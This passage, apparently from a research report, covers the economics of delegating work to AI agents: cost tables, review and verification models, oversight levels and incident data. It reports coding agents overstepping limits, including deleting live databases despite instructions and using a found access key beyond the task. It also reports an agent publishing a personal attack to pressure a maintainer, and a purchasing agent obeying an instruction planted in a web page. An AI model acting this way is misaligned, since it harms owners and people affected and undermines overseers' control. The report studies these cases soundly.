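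The model measures the work left for people by entropy, the amount of uncertainty that remains after the system answers. Suppose a worker sorts parts into eight equally common types. Identifying a part takes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits. If the system narrows the choice to two equally likely types, one bit remains. If a person's time is proportional to the uncertainty, the system saves two-thirds of that time, even though it never identifies a part on its own.

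Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating, mostly through partial automation, for companies that build their own systems. That share rises sharply if one supplier serves every company that needs the task done. The 11% estimate comes from a different model than the earlier 23%, so the difference doesn't mean that automation became less attractive.

An example shows how sharing the cost of a system changes the choice. Suppose one system does 70% of a task for $30,000 a year, another does 95% for $80,000, and people do the rest. The table gives the total annual cost to a small company that pays $20,000 in wages for the task and a larger one that pays $100,000. In the last column, 100 companies split the cost of the system equally.

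| Company | Share automated | Own system | Shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Small | 70% | $36,000 | $6,300 |
| Small | 95% | $81,000 | $1,800 |
| Large | None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Large | 70% | $60,000 | $30,300 |
| Large | 95% | $85,000 | $5,800 |

Without a shared system, the small company should leave the work to people and the large one should automate 70% of it. With one, both should automate 95%. General-purpose language models allow this kind of sharing on a huge scale. Robots benefit much less from it. Manufacturers can share software and designs, but as Nakamura points out, they must build, install and maintain every machine separately.

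Fixed costs also make the hourly wage a poor guide to which tasks companies automate first. Suppose a $2 million system could do half of either of two jobs. One job employs 1,000 people at $15 an hour, or $30 million a year in total. The other employs five specialists at $150 an hour, or $1.5 million a year. Automating half of the low-paid job saves $15 million a year, compared with $750,000 for the specialists' job, so the low-paid job is a much better target even though it pays a tenth as much per hour.

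## Which tasks came first across the economy, and why

By late 2026, companies had given agents the most freedom in routine programming, searches for security flaws and simple customer questions. Lawyers and large trading firms still made the final decisions, and people did nearly all physical work. The table compares these kinds of work and puts customer service and physical work on separate rows because they turned out so differently. Some of the pay and loss figures are assumptions from the earlier examples, not measurements.

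| Work | Human pay per hour | Agent or robot cost | Loss from an uncaught error | Time for an error to show | Can it be undone? | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research at AI companies | $150 | About 3% of pay for routine code, over 100% for some research | From ten minutes' work to a $5 million training run | Minutes for code, months for research ideas | Usually, before release | Early for code, late for research choices |
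| Security searches | $60 | 30–100% of pay | A missed flaw can lead to a $4 million breach | Minutes for some flaws, years for missed ones | A report can, a bad fix may not | Early for finding flaws, late for fixing them |
| Trading | High | 2–49 cents a decision | $1,000 per basis point on $10 million | Hours for a blunder, years for weak skill | Only at the new price | Early for small accounts, late for large ones |
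| Legal work | $600 | Under 1% of pay for reading and drafting | Up to the whole case | Minutes for a fake citation, years for a contract flaw | Drafts can, filings often cannot | Late, except for small debts |
| Customer service | $8–$25 | 5–15% of pay per attempt | $20–$500 | Days, if the customer returns | Usually | Early for routine questions |
| Physical work | $15–$30 | Usually over 100% of pay | From a broken plate to an injury | Usually seconds | Often not | Late outside spaces built for machines |

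Pay does not predict this order well. Litigators earn far more than customer service staff, yet agents were allowed to work alone on customer questions first. The cost ratio alone is no better a predictor, because a model can read legal documents for under 1% of a reviewer's pay. The time an error takes to show is a better predictor. Tasks whose errors show quickly tended to come first, while errors in trading and law can take years to show. Physical work is the exception, because mistakes are usually obvious at once but robots cost too much.

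All six rows fit the rule that companies hand over work early if the agent is cheaper than a person and somebody can check the result quickly. But other rules would also fit so few rows. Usage records cover thousands of tasks, so they allow a better test.

### How much agent activity is software

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 998,481 tool calls by field. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message. These calls came through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Nearly half were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance, business intelligence and online retail each made up a few per cent at most. Ontargetish's *AI agents hit 50% in code, 4% in sales* attributes more exact figures to the same study: 49.7% for software,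 4.3% for sales, 4.0% for finance and 0.9% for legal work.

Counting tool calls exaggerates software's lead, because programming takes many small steps. If a programming task takes 50 calls and every other task takes ten, software could account for half of all calls but only a sixth of the tasks. The data also come from only one AI developer, Anthropic, and Claude sorted them. Anthropic could not always tell a real action from a test, so some of the trades and security attacks in the sample may have been simulated.

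Other evidence suggests that the concentration is real. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools that connect agents to other systems through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Software tools made up 67% of the total and 90% of downloads. Downloads overstate the share somewhat, because developers download tools more than other users do. On Smithery, a registry that counts uses instead, the share was about 80%.

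Stein also collected figures from other companies' products. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many developers. It made up 30% of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, but only 6.5% of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. These occupations employ under 2% of the world's workers, so they are overrepresented in all three products.

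Finance looks less like a latecomer in a survey Stein cites, in which 69 practitioners named the fields where they had deployed agents. Technology came first with 48%, followed by finance and banking with 44%, corporate services with 42% and legal compliance with 17%. Because the survey counts a bank with one small agent the same as a software company with thousands, financial firms may have tried agents almost as widely as technology companies while using them much less.

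Outside software, AI use is not concentrated in well-paid work. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) reports that computing tasks made up 46% of API traffic in November 2025, and that fixing software errors was the most common task, at one record in ten. Office and administrative support was the second-largest group, at 13%. Companies were using Claude for email, document processing and scheduling, work that rarely pays well.

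Stein rated the stakes of agents' tools by how strongly workers in the matching occupation say their decisions affect other people, money or reputation. Most tools that let agents change something, such as a file, belonged to occupations in the middle of the scale rather than at the top, although tools for financial transactions were spreading fast. The rating is crude because a programmer gets the same score for editing a test file as for editing a bank's payment system.

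### Expensive tasks that businesses use more

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cost affects what businesses use Claude for, using a million API records from August 2025. Customers pay by the token, so some tasks cost much more than others. Computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet computing tasks accounted for 44% of use. Across broad occupational groups, a 1% higher cost went with a 3% larger share of use.

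The relationship reversed when Appel and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupational group and adjusted for how people work with Claude on them. A 1% higher cost was then associated with 0.29% less use, so a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%. They called this analysis preliminary and interpreted it to mean that businesses are only weakly sensitive to price and care more about what the model can do and what the work is worth.

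That may well be right, but the correlation between cost and use doesn't prove it. A task costs more when it needs more text, and complex tasks that need a lot of text are often valuable too. Suppose a debugging run costs $1 and saves $40 of a programmer's time, while a batch of sales emails costs 60 cents and saves $5. A company that counted every cent would still prefer debugging, because it nets $39 rather than $4.40. The records include the costs but not the savings. They also don't measure how often Claude succeeded at each task, which could matter because models are especially good at programming.

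Part of the correlation could come from how the study counts use. Each record is one prompt and one reply, so a long programming session can appear many times. Later prompts in a session usually repeat the earlier text, which makes them more expensive. Long sessions would therefore raise both the recorded use and the average cost of programming tasks, even if nobody preferred expensive work.

The sample also leaves out every task that companies considered too expensive to give to Claude, so the estimate of 0.29 may not apply at higher prices. Businesses can be almost indifferent to price when agents are cheap, but they probably become very sensitive to it as an agent's cost approaches a person's pay. If the estimate held at any price, a tenfold increase would cut use by about half. But if an agent costs 20% of a person's pay, the same increase would make it twice as expensive as the person,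 and most buyers would stop using it.

Access to information may also explain some of the pattern. Appel and colleagues found that tasks with ten times as much input had only about 2.4 times as much output, so complex work requires companies to supply a lot of background. A programmer's agent can find most of what it needs in the code, but some of the background for a sales strategy may be things account managers know and haven't written down, which cheaper tokens would not provide. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies, similarly reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

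### Better models for better-paid tasks

Price and pay seem to affect which model people choose. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) examined use in February 2026, when Opus was Anthropic's most capable class of model and cost more per token than the others. Paying users of the chat product chose Opus for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. For every extra $10 an hour that a task pays in the labour market, the share of conversations using Opus was 1.5 percentage points higher in the chat product and 2.8 points higher through the API. If the relationship is linear, the share would be about 20 points higher in chat and 36 points higher through the API for a $150-an-hour task than for a $20-an-hour one.

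The steeper slope fits how customers pay. API customers pay per token, while chat subscribers pay a flat fee with usage limits. But API customers also run automated workflows, which gives them more reason to match the model to the task.

This is sorting by price between models, which is weaker evidence than sorting between agents and people. Everyone in the data had already decided to use Claude, so the same slope could appear even if every model cost far less than people. Well-paid tasks also tend to be harder, so users might choose Opus for them even if every model cost the same.

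The selection argument also assumes that an agent costs roughly the same to run on higher-paid work. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report casts doubt on this. Marketing managers earn about 2.2 times as much as editors ($80 an hour compared with $37), but conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens, so the agent's cost rose slightly faster than pay. But conversations don't all cover the same amount of human work, so the marketing tasks may also have saved more time.

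The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used a twentieth as many tokens, and less than a fiftieth as many relative to hourly pay. On price alone, pharmacists' questions would be among the first work to hand over completely, but a wrong answer about a drug can injure a patient.

If Ord's picture is right, users should start with the most valuable tasks and add less valuable ones as the price falls. The average value of tasks in Claude's chat product fell slightly between January 2025 and February 2026, from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, measured by the pay of people who do such work. That was still well above the average American wage of $37.30, according to Built In's *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job*. But Anthropic attributes the fall mostly to simple factual questions, such as sports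 results, and to programmers moving from chat to the API, neither of which requires a lower price.

Agents instead took on more valuable work over time. In a study of its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic estimated the value of tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings. The estimated value of the typical task rose about 25% over seven months, with increases in almost every kind of work. This would happen if users started with modest tasks and handed over more valuable ones as agents improved and trust grew. If high prices had been the main obstacle, cheaper agents should have brought in less valuable work.

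### Ease of measurement as a rival explanation

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the line between work for machines and work for people depends on what can be measured. In their model, agents do a task productively only if it passes two tests. The cost of automating it must be below a person's wage, and the cost of verifying the result must be below the most the buyer would pay for checking. Their two costs are, in slightly simplified notation:

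cost to automate = H / (K × D)

cost to verify = w × t / S

H is the amount of information the task involves, K is computing power, and D is the public and private knowledge an agent can draw on. In the second formula, t is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right, S is the checker's experience, and w is the checker's wage. More computing power lowers the first cost but not the second, so agents can do more and more work that people cannot afford to check.

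A more experienced checker lowers the cost of checking only if their speed outweighs their higher pay. Suppose a junior checker has an S of 1 and earns $100 an hour, while a senior one has an S of 4 and earns $600 an hour. For a result that takes an hour to become apparent, the formula gives a cost of $100 for the junior and $150 for the senior, who is four times as fast but earns six times as much.

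The two tests divide work into four zones. The table gives the names that Catalini and colleagues use, with examples from the kinds of work compared above.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: routine code | Runaway Risk Zone: contracts whose flaws take years to appear |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: welding | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing a research direction |

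Catalini and colleagues argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely adopted uses of generative AI because a person can check each of them in seconds. These uses also needed few tokens, so their low price would explain their early adoption equally well.

The verification formula probably overstates the cost of delay. It includes the whole wait because somebody is liable for the result until it is known to be right or wrong. If a contract flaw takes five working years of 2,000 hours each to appear and the checker earns $600 an hour, an S of 1 gives a cost of $6 million. A firm could instead pay an experienced lawyer $600 to reread the contract for an hour. The lawyer might miss the flaw, but the firm would get some evidence without waiting five years.

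Price is still part of the theory, since the first test compares the agent's cost with a wage. Catalini and colleagues also expect many companies to use agents for unverifiable work, because the company keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. Banks and law firms have mostly been more cautious, probably in part because a bank bears the losses from its own bad trades and a court can sanction the lawyer who signs a filing.

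### Cases that separate the two explanations

Routine software work is both cheap for agents to do and quick for programs to check, so it can't show which of the two leads to early automation. Physical work is better evidence. An employer can easily see whether a robot has packed a box, but robots usually cost too much for such work to be automated early.

Legal work, by contrast, is evidence against price as the main obstacle to automation. Agents are cheap there, yet lawyers still review their work, partly because agents make too many mistakes for court papers and partly because professional rules make a lawyer check even a citation that anyone could look up in minutes. Lawyers' caution is only weaker evidence that measurability is the main obstacle.

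Comparing departments inside Anthropic removes some of these differences. Price cannot explain why engineers had agents write so much more text than legal staff did, because a token costs the same in every department. Ease of testing can explain part of the gap, but some of its effect comes from making models more capable, because developers can train them on tasks that a program scores. A company might therefore delegate programming first even if checking took no effort for any task.

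The early automation of customer service rules out the simplest price explanation, that the best-paid work is automated first. It fits a version based on the cost ratio and, less neatly, the measurability argument, since some cases are closed without being solved.

Large firms held back from automating trading, although both explanations seem to put it near the front, since a decision costs almost nothing compared with the money at stake and a profit or loss appears quickly. Measurability can explain the delay only if it refers to the years needed to tell skill from luck, rather than the seconds needed to calculate a profit. A simpler explanation is that the agents lacked ability. Wang found no significant trading skill, and a firm has no reason to automate bad decisions, however cheap they are.

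In security work, both price and ease of checking affect how agents are used. Anthropic's researchers chose which flaws to look for partly by how easy they were to check, and Tenable saved its expensive model for occasional deep searches because of the price. Tenable's rationing fits the selection argument, and it appears where an agent's cost is close to a person's pay. In most office work the agent is far cheaper than the person, so a further price cut would probably change the order of automation less than better models or quicker ways to check their work would.

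## How much checking high-stakes work gets, and how much error it can bear

A company that gives work to an agent also has to decide how much of that work to check. Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour. An hour of review adds 20% to the cost of a $500 agent run, but 2,000% to the cost of a $5 run, so skipping review is much more tempting when agents are cheap. If two vendors sell at cost, the one that skips the hour of review can undercut the other by 95% on the $5 run, but by only 17% on the $500 run.

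However, the price of a run doesn't change the value of reviewing it. If an hour of checking costs $100 and lowers the chance of a $10,000 loss from 5% to 1%, it saves $400 on average, whichever agent did the work. A buyer who counted every cost would review both runs. Expensive agents should get more review mainly because buyers would give them work with more at stake. Most agents cost far less than people, so the amount of checking depends less on the agent's price than on the stakes, the agent's error rate and the reviewers' attention, which was already the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

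### When a review is worth its cost

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simple rule for a single piece of work. Let q be the chance that the work is right, L the stakes, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that an error remains afterwards. Accepting the work straight away costs (1 − q)L on average, and reviewing it first costs c + rL. Review is cheaper if

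1 − q > r + c/L

Suppose a review costs $100 and leaves errors in 1% of the work. With $1,000 at stake, a company should review an agent's work if the agent errs more than 11% of the time. That threshold falls to 2% with $10,000 at stake and to just over 1% with $1 million. The threshold depends mostly on the price of the review when stakes are low, and mostly on the reviewer's error rate when they are high. A reviewer who leaves as many errors as the agent makes is not worth paying, whatever the stakes.

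Agents complicate this rule because one mistake can spread through many actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the company's monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

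Their model gives the expected cost per action as

T(a) = (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, and h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action before errors spread. β measures how much worse the harm becomes as more actions go unreviewed. Raising a slightly saves c in review and adds h(1 + 2βa) in harm. The total is lowest where these are equal, which gives

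a* = (c − h)/(2βh)

The company should review everything if the result is below 0 and nothing if it is above 1. The table uses a review cost of $10 and a β of 1.5.

| Expected harm per unreviewed action (h) | Best unreviewed share | Cost if all reviewed | Cost if none reviewed | Cost at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100% | $10.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $3 | 78% | $10.00 | $7.50 | $7.28 |
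| $8 | 8% | $10.00 | $20.00 | $9.92 |
| $12 | 0% | $10.00 | $30.00 | $10.00 |

The last three rows match the cases that Darapaneni and colleagues plot, though they mistakenly describe the harm in the 78% case as a third of the review cost. The result fits a ratio of 0.3. At exactly a third, the best unreviewed share would be 67%.

A roughly correct estimate of the harm matters more than finding the exact share of work to review. With a harm of $3, the best mix is only 22 cents cheaper than reviewing nothing, and with a harm of $8, it is only 8 cents cheaper than reviewing everything. But with a harm of $12, reviewing nothing costs three times as much as reviewing everything.

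Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so the percentages are only illustrative. They also note that cost isn't always the deciding factor. For example, they treat automated decisions that have legal effects on a person as requiring full review at any price, because European data protection law limits such decisions.

They also suggest that a company spend no more than about 37% of the loss it is trying to prevent, a cap taken from research on computer security. The best mix in their own review model exceeds this cap. With a harm of $8 and an expected loss of $20 without any review, review costs $9.17, or 46% of that loss. The cap depends on assumptions about how quickly the benefits of protection diminish, and reviewing actions one at a time may not satisfy them.

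### Reviewers who miss errors

The review model assumes that a review prevents all the harm. If reviewers prevent only a share k of it, the best unreviewed share becomes (c − kh)/(2βh). With a harm of $8 and reviewers who prevent half of it, that share rises from 8% to 25%. Reviewing everything is then worthwhile only if the harm exceeds $20. Worse reviewers make each review less valuable, so the best number of reviews falls even though more harm gets through.

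A company with a quality target may have to reject the agent instead. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates the smallest share of outputs that reviewers must check to reach a target:

minimum share = (target − agent's success rate) / (agent's error rate × reviewers' catch rate)

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch and fix 65% of its errors, they must check at least 85% of its outputs to reach 80% accuracy. High-stakes work can have much stricter targets. If the agent is right 95% of the time and the target is 99%, the same reviewers can't meet it, because even checking everything would raise accuracy to only 98.25%. Reviewers who caught and fixed 90% of errors could meet the target by checking 89% of the work. When no amount of review is enough, Azevedo recommends a better agent, better reviewers or smaller tasks.

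Good reviewers can also make an agent look better than it is. In one of Azevedo's examples, the agent is right about 67% of the time and reviewers fix 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the finished work might conclude that the agent no longer needs review and end it, and accuracy would then fall to 67%. To avoid this, the company has to record how often the agent is right before review.

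In Azevedo's model, agents that are right about 75% of the time get the most supervised work, because reviewers rarely find errors in stronger agents' work and have to redo too much of weaker agents' work. But this result doesn't account for the stakes. If one output in 1,000 contains an error that would cost $1 million, a perfect review is worth $1,000 per output, even though it almost never finds an error. Azevedo tested the theory mostly in simulations, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

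### How error tolerance falls as stakes rise

Reviewers also have to decide how long to spend on each piece of work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would cost more than it is expected to save by catching errors.

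This gives a threshold, q†, for the agent's error rate. Below it, checking isn't worth the time:

q† = κ / (cost of an uncaught error − cost of repairing a caught one)

Checking, repairs and the harm from uncaught errors are all measured in minutes of work. If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an uncaught error does harm equal to 10 hours of work, the threshold q† is 0.85%. When the agent's error rate q is higher than that, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†). The table extends the example to higher stakes, for an agent that errs in 10% of its drafts. The last column shows how many consecutive error-free drafts a company would have to audit to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below the threshold.

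| Cost of an uncaught error | Highest error rate at which checking can stop | Checking time per draft | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 12 minutes | 352 |
| 100 hours | 0.083% | 24 minutes | about 3,600 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0083% | 35 minutes | about 36,000 |

When the stakes rise a hundredfold, the tolerable error rate falls to about a hundredth, but the checking time only triples. High-stakes work may therefore be quite cheap to check well, provided the reviewer keeps finding errors at the same rate throughout the search. Lijo shows that the relationship changes under other assumptions about the search. Extra time also doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know enough to recognise a mistake.

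A better agent doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors in the finished work. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1% in the 10-hour example, the best checking time drops from 12 minutes to less than one, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, as before. Finished work improves only when the agent's error rate falls below the threshold or checking becomes easier.

The number of audits needed to justify leaving an agent unchecked is a serious obstacle for the most valuable work. An insurer might process 36,000 similar small claims in a year, but no law firm handles that many similar mergers. An agent that does rare, high-stakes work may therefore never build up a long enough record, even if it is reliable enough to be left unchecked. The audits would also cost $1.8 million if each of the 36,000 took half an hour at $100 an hour.

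### What people check in practice

These models imply that people should check more when the stakes are higher. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls allows a rough test of this. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. Only 0.8% of the calls seemed to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

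If irreversible actions lacked human involvement as often as the others did, about 2,200 calls in the sample were both irreversible and unsupervised. The real number could be higher. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

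Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Complex tasks don't always have high stakes, so this drop doesn't necessarily contradict the models' predictions. An experimental compiler can fail without harming anyone, while a one-line change to a payment system can be dangerous.

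Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. Approving each action becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Records from Claude Code fit the second explanation. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 past sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

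Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This can work well for code, which a programmer can test and undo. It works badly for payments and emails, which may already have been sent by the time the user steps in. Anthropic notes that checking work in law, medicine or finance can take much more effort, which may make people slower to trust agents there.

Anthropic had Claude rate each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings within groups of similar actions. The table lists some of the groups with the highest average risk or autonomy ratings.

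| Actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

In these examples, agents had less autonomy when the risk was higher, as the review model predicts. But the examples come from lists of extreme cases, and one group in the same lists is an exception. Agents that hid code for stealing access keys scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests.

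The risk rating of 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading is hard to interpret because Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. If they were simulated, the low rating makes sense and the high autonomy is not a concern. If they were real, the rating seems low for agents that could lose their owners' money, and people were letting them trade with little supervision, as the owners of the memecoin agents did.

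The study doesn't compare expensive runs with cheap ones, so it can't show whether a high price leads to more checking. It also measures human involvement per action, but a person who carefully reads the result of a 100-step task may catch more errors than one who clicks "approve" 100 times.

### Concentrating safety spending on a few actions

A company could reserve its most expensive safeguards, such as specially vetted models, several separate monitors or an expert's approval, for the few actions that could do the most harm. If an ordinary action costs $1 and the company spends $100 on each of the most dangerous 0.1%, the average cost per action is 0.999 × $1 + 0.001 × $100, or about $1.10.

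Safeguards that would make an agent a hundred times as expensive if the company used them everywhere would therefore add only about 10% to the total cost. This partly answers the common objection that companies with expensive safety measures will lose their customers to careless ones, since a 10% difference in price is much easier to survive than a hundredfold one.

The calculation assumes the company can pick out the dangerous 0.1%. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the dangerous actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 1.1% of all actions then get the expensive treatment, and the total cost roughly doubles. Eleven in twelve flagged actions are harmless, while a tenth of the dangerous ones get no extra protection. If the classifier flags only 0.1% of harmless actions, the total cost rises by 19%.

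Irreversible actions may be easier to recognise than dangerous ones. Based on Anthropic's figure that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, spending ten times as much on each of them would probably add about 7% to the total cost, and spending a hundred times as much would add 79%. But much of that money would go on safeguards for harmless emails. The safeguards would also miss some reversible mistakes that do lasting harm because nobody notices them for months.

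A company can avoid some of this sorting by controlling what agents can access. Many businesses let only a few employees make payments from the company's bank account, and everyone else has to submit a request. An agent without access to the account can't make a payment itself, however badly it or a classifier misjudges the risk. Automatic limits on trading work similarly.

Harm can also build up through actions that each look safe. In the purchasing example, the trouble began when the agent read a web page, a step few companies would ask an expert to approve. Each order was small enough for the agent to place without approval. A limit on total spending or a weekly comparison with market prices would have caught the problem sooner than closer inspection of any single order.

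### Why companies may still check too little

The company that decides how much to check often bears only part of the harm. Suppose a review costs $10 and the expected harm from an unreviewed action is $12, of which the company would pay $3. With a β of 1.5, leaving 78% of actions unreviewed cuts the company's own cost per action from $10 to $7.28, but raises the total cost, including harm to other people, from $10 to $22.44.

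Similarly, in a model by Catalini and colleagues, a company's spending on checks falls towards the minimum as its liability for harm approaches zero. They recommend liability and insurance rules that would make companies pay for more of the damage they cause. Lawyers' duty to review what they file has a similar purpose.

Employees may also bear less of the loss than their employers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check the result. A worker who is bad at finding the AI's mistakes gains little from checking, and may sensibly skip it even when this harms the employer. A small change in a worker's ability can change which option they choose. A more capable AI system can lower the quality of finished work if it leads weak checkers to stop doing the task themselves.

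Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with records of one clinician reading medical scans in 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts' diagnoses in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with an AI system, which was right in 36.8% on its own. Using the AI system cut the time per case by about a third. Under the model, the clinician is estimated to have caught only 9% of the AI system's errors. The drop in the clinician's accuracy amounts to just two cases, so it could easily be chance.

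Checking costs more when work is urgent, because time spent reviewing one draft delays everything else in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds this delay to the cost of review and finds that a busy reviewer should let riskier drafts through. In the earlier example with an expected harm of $8, the company should leave 8% of actions unreviewed. If delays raise the cost of a review from $10 to $20, the best unreviewed share rises to 50%. Reviewing less can be sensible for a company that is short of reviewers, but it means that oversight may weaken just as agents take on more work.

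Reviewers also check too little when they underestimate how often the agent makes errors. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial reports with nine figures each. The instructions counted each check as 3 minutes and an uncaught error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the reports contained an error. The true rate was 30%, and when Lijo told the reviewer this, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked only about two figures per report, and 22.5% of the reports went out with an error.

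The false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per report and caused errors worth 135 minutes. An added instruction to treat claims about the agent's record as unverified only lowered the share of reports with errors to 17.5%. The experiment used 40 reports and one AI model, so people might behave differently, but it shows how a misleading record can make a reviewer miss mistakes it is able to find.

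Experiments suggest that higher stakes can make people more careful with AI output. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn money for correct answers relied less on AI advice and were right more often. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which people checked AI outputs more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. It adds that researchers have rarely tested whether such findings apply to agents that act on their own.

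Rewards for careful checking can make people rely on AI too little. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but also less likely to follow it when it was better than they were. That tradeoff may be acceptable in high-stakes work. In Lijo's example where each missed error loses 10 hours, a reviewer who overestimates the agent's reliability tenfold can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including the time later lost to missed errors, while one who underestimates it tenfold loses about 7 minutes.

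## Where alignment failures show up first

An agent that pursues something its user never wanted may do so thousands of times before anybody notices. The work where alignment failures are most common can therefore differ from the work where people first see them. A simple product separates the two:

failures seen = number of runs × failure rate × chance of detection

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split for public incident counts. It warns that a count can rise because AI systems do harm more often, because more people use them, or because people report harm more readily.

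Suppose companies run coding agents a million times a year and trading agents a thousand times, and both have alignment failures in 0.1% of runs. If people detect half of the coding failures, they see 500 a year, about one every 18 hours. If they detect 90% of the trading failures, they see 0.9 a year on average and have a 41% chance of seeing none in a given year. A bank could easily conclude that its agents are safer than coding agents, although the failure rate is the same.

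The first very costly failure may come from a task where failures are rarer, such as trading. If coding agents fail 1,000 times a year at $100 per failure, and trading agents are expected to fail once at $1 million, the coding failures cost $100,000 in total, a tenth of the expected trading loss. But this assumes that every coding failure is small. If one in a thousand destroys something worth $1 million, coding agents are also expected to cause one $1 million failure a year.

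A high price reduces how often people run agents. If it cuts use by nine-tenths, people see only a tenth as many failures, even though the agents are no safer. This weakens Ord's hope that a period of high prices would give researchers time to study such systems, if the researchers rely on failures in ordinary use. They can also test for failures deliberately, as Anthropic (2026) did in simulations with models from six developers. Simulations can show what a model is able to do under chosen conditions, but they don't measure how often it does so at work.

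### Mistakes and alignment failures in real incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best-known agent incidents. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent had repeated instructions not to make changes, but it issued several damaging commands without asking for approval.

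A similar case followed in April 2026 at the start-up PocketOS. Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus found an access key in the company's code during a routine task. The agent used the key to reach the live database, then deleted it and its backups. SecurityLab (2026) reported that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

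One way to tell a mistake from an alignment failure is to ask whether the agent would have acted differently if it had understood the situation. Opus 5 would probably have left the database alone if it had known it was live, so that case looks like a mistake. Replit's agent already had the instruction it needed, so its deletion looks more like an alignment failure. But it may have lost track of the instruction during a long session, which would be a lack of ability.

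The PocketOS case seems to involve both overreach and error. The agent went beyond a routine task by using a key it happened to find, even if it then deleted the database by mistake.

In the clearest candidate for an alignment failure, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Anthropic calls the incident a warning sign. The attack would have been unacceptable even if the agent had had better information about the code. Unless the agent's owner told it to write the attack, it was pursuing a goal that nobody had given it.

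All four incidents happened in software work, where people use agents most, and none needed an unusually expensive agent. The PocketOS task was routine, but the agent could reach a database the company depended on. The stakes came from the agent's access to other systems, which a buyer could easily overlook by considering only the value of the task.

### What incident databases can show

Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 487 events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The table groups them by how they were discovered and gives the number in which someone suffered real harm.

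| How the event came to light | Events | Events with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

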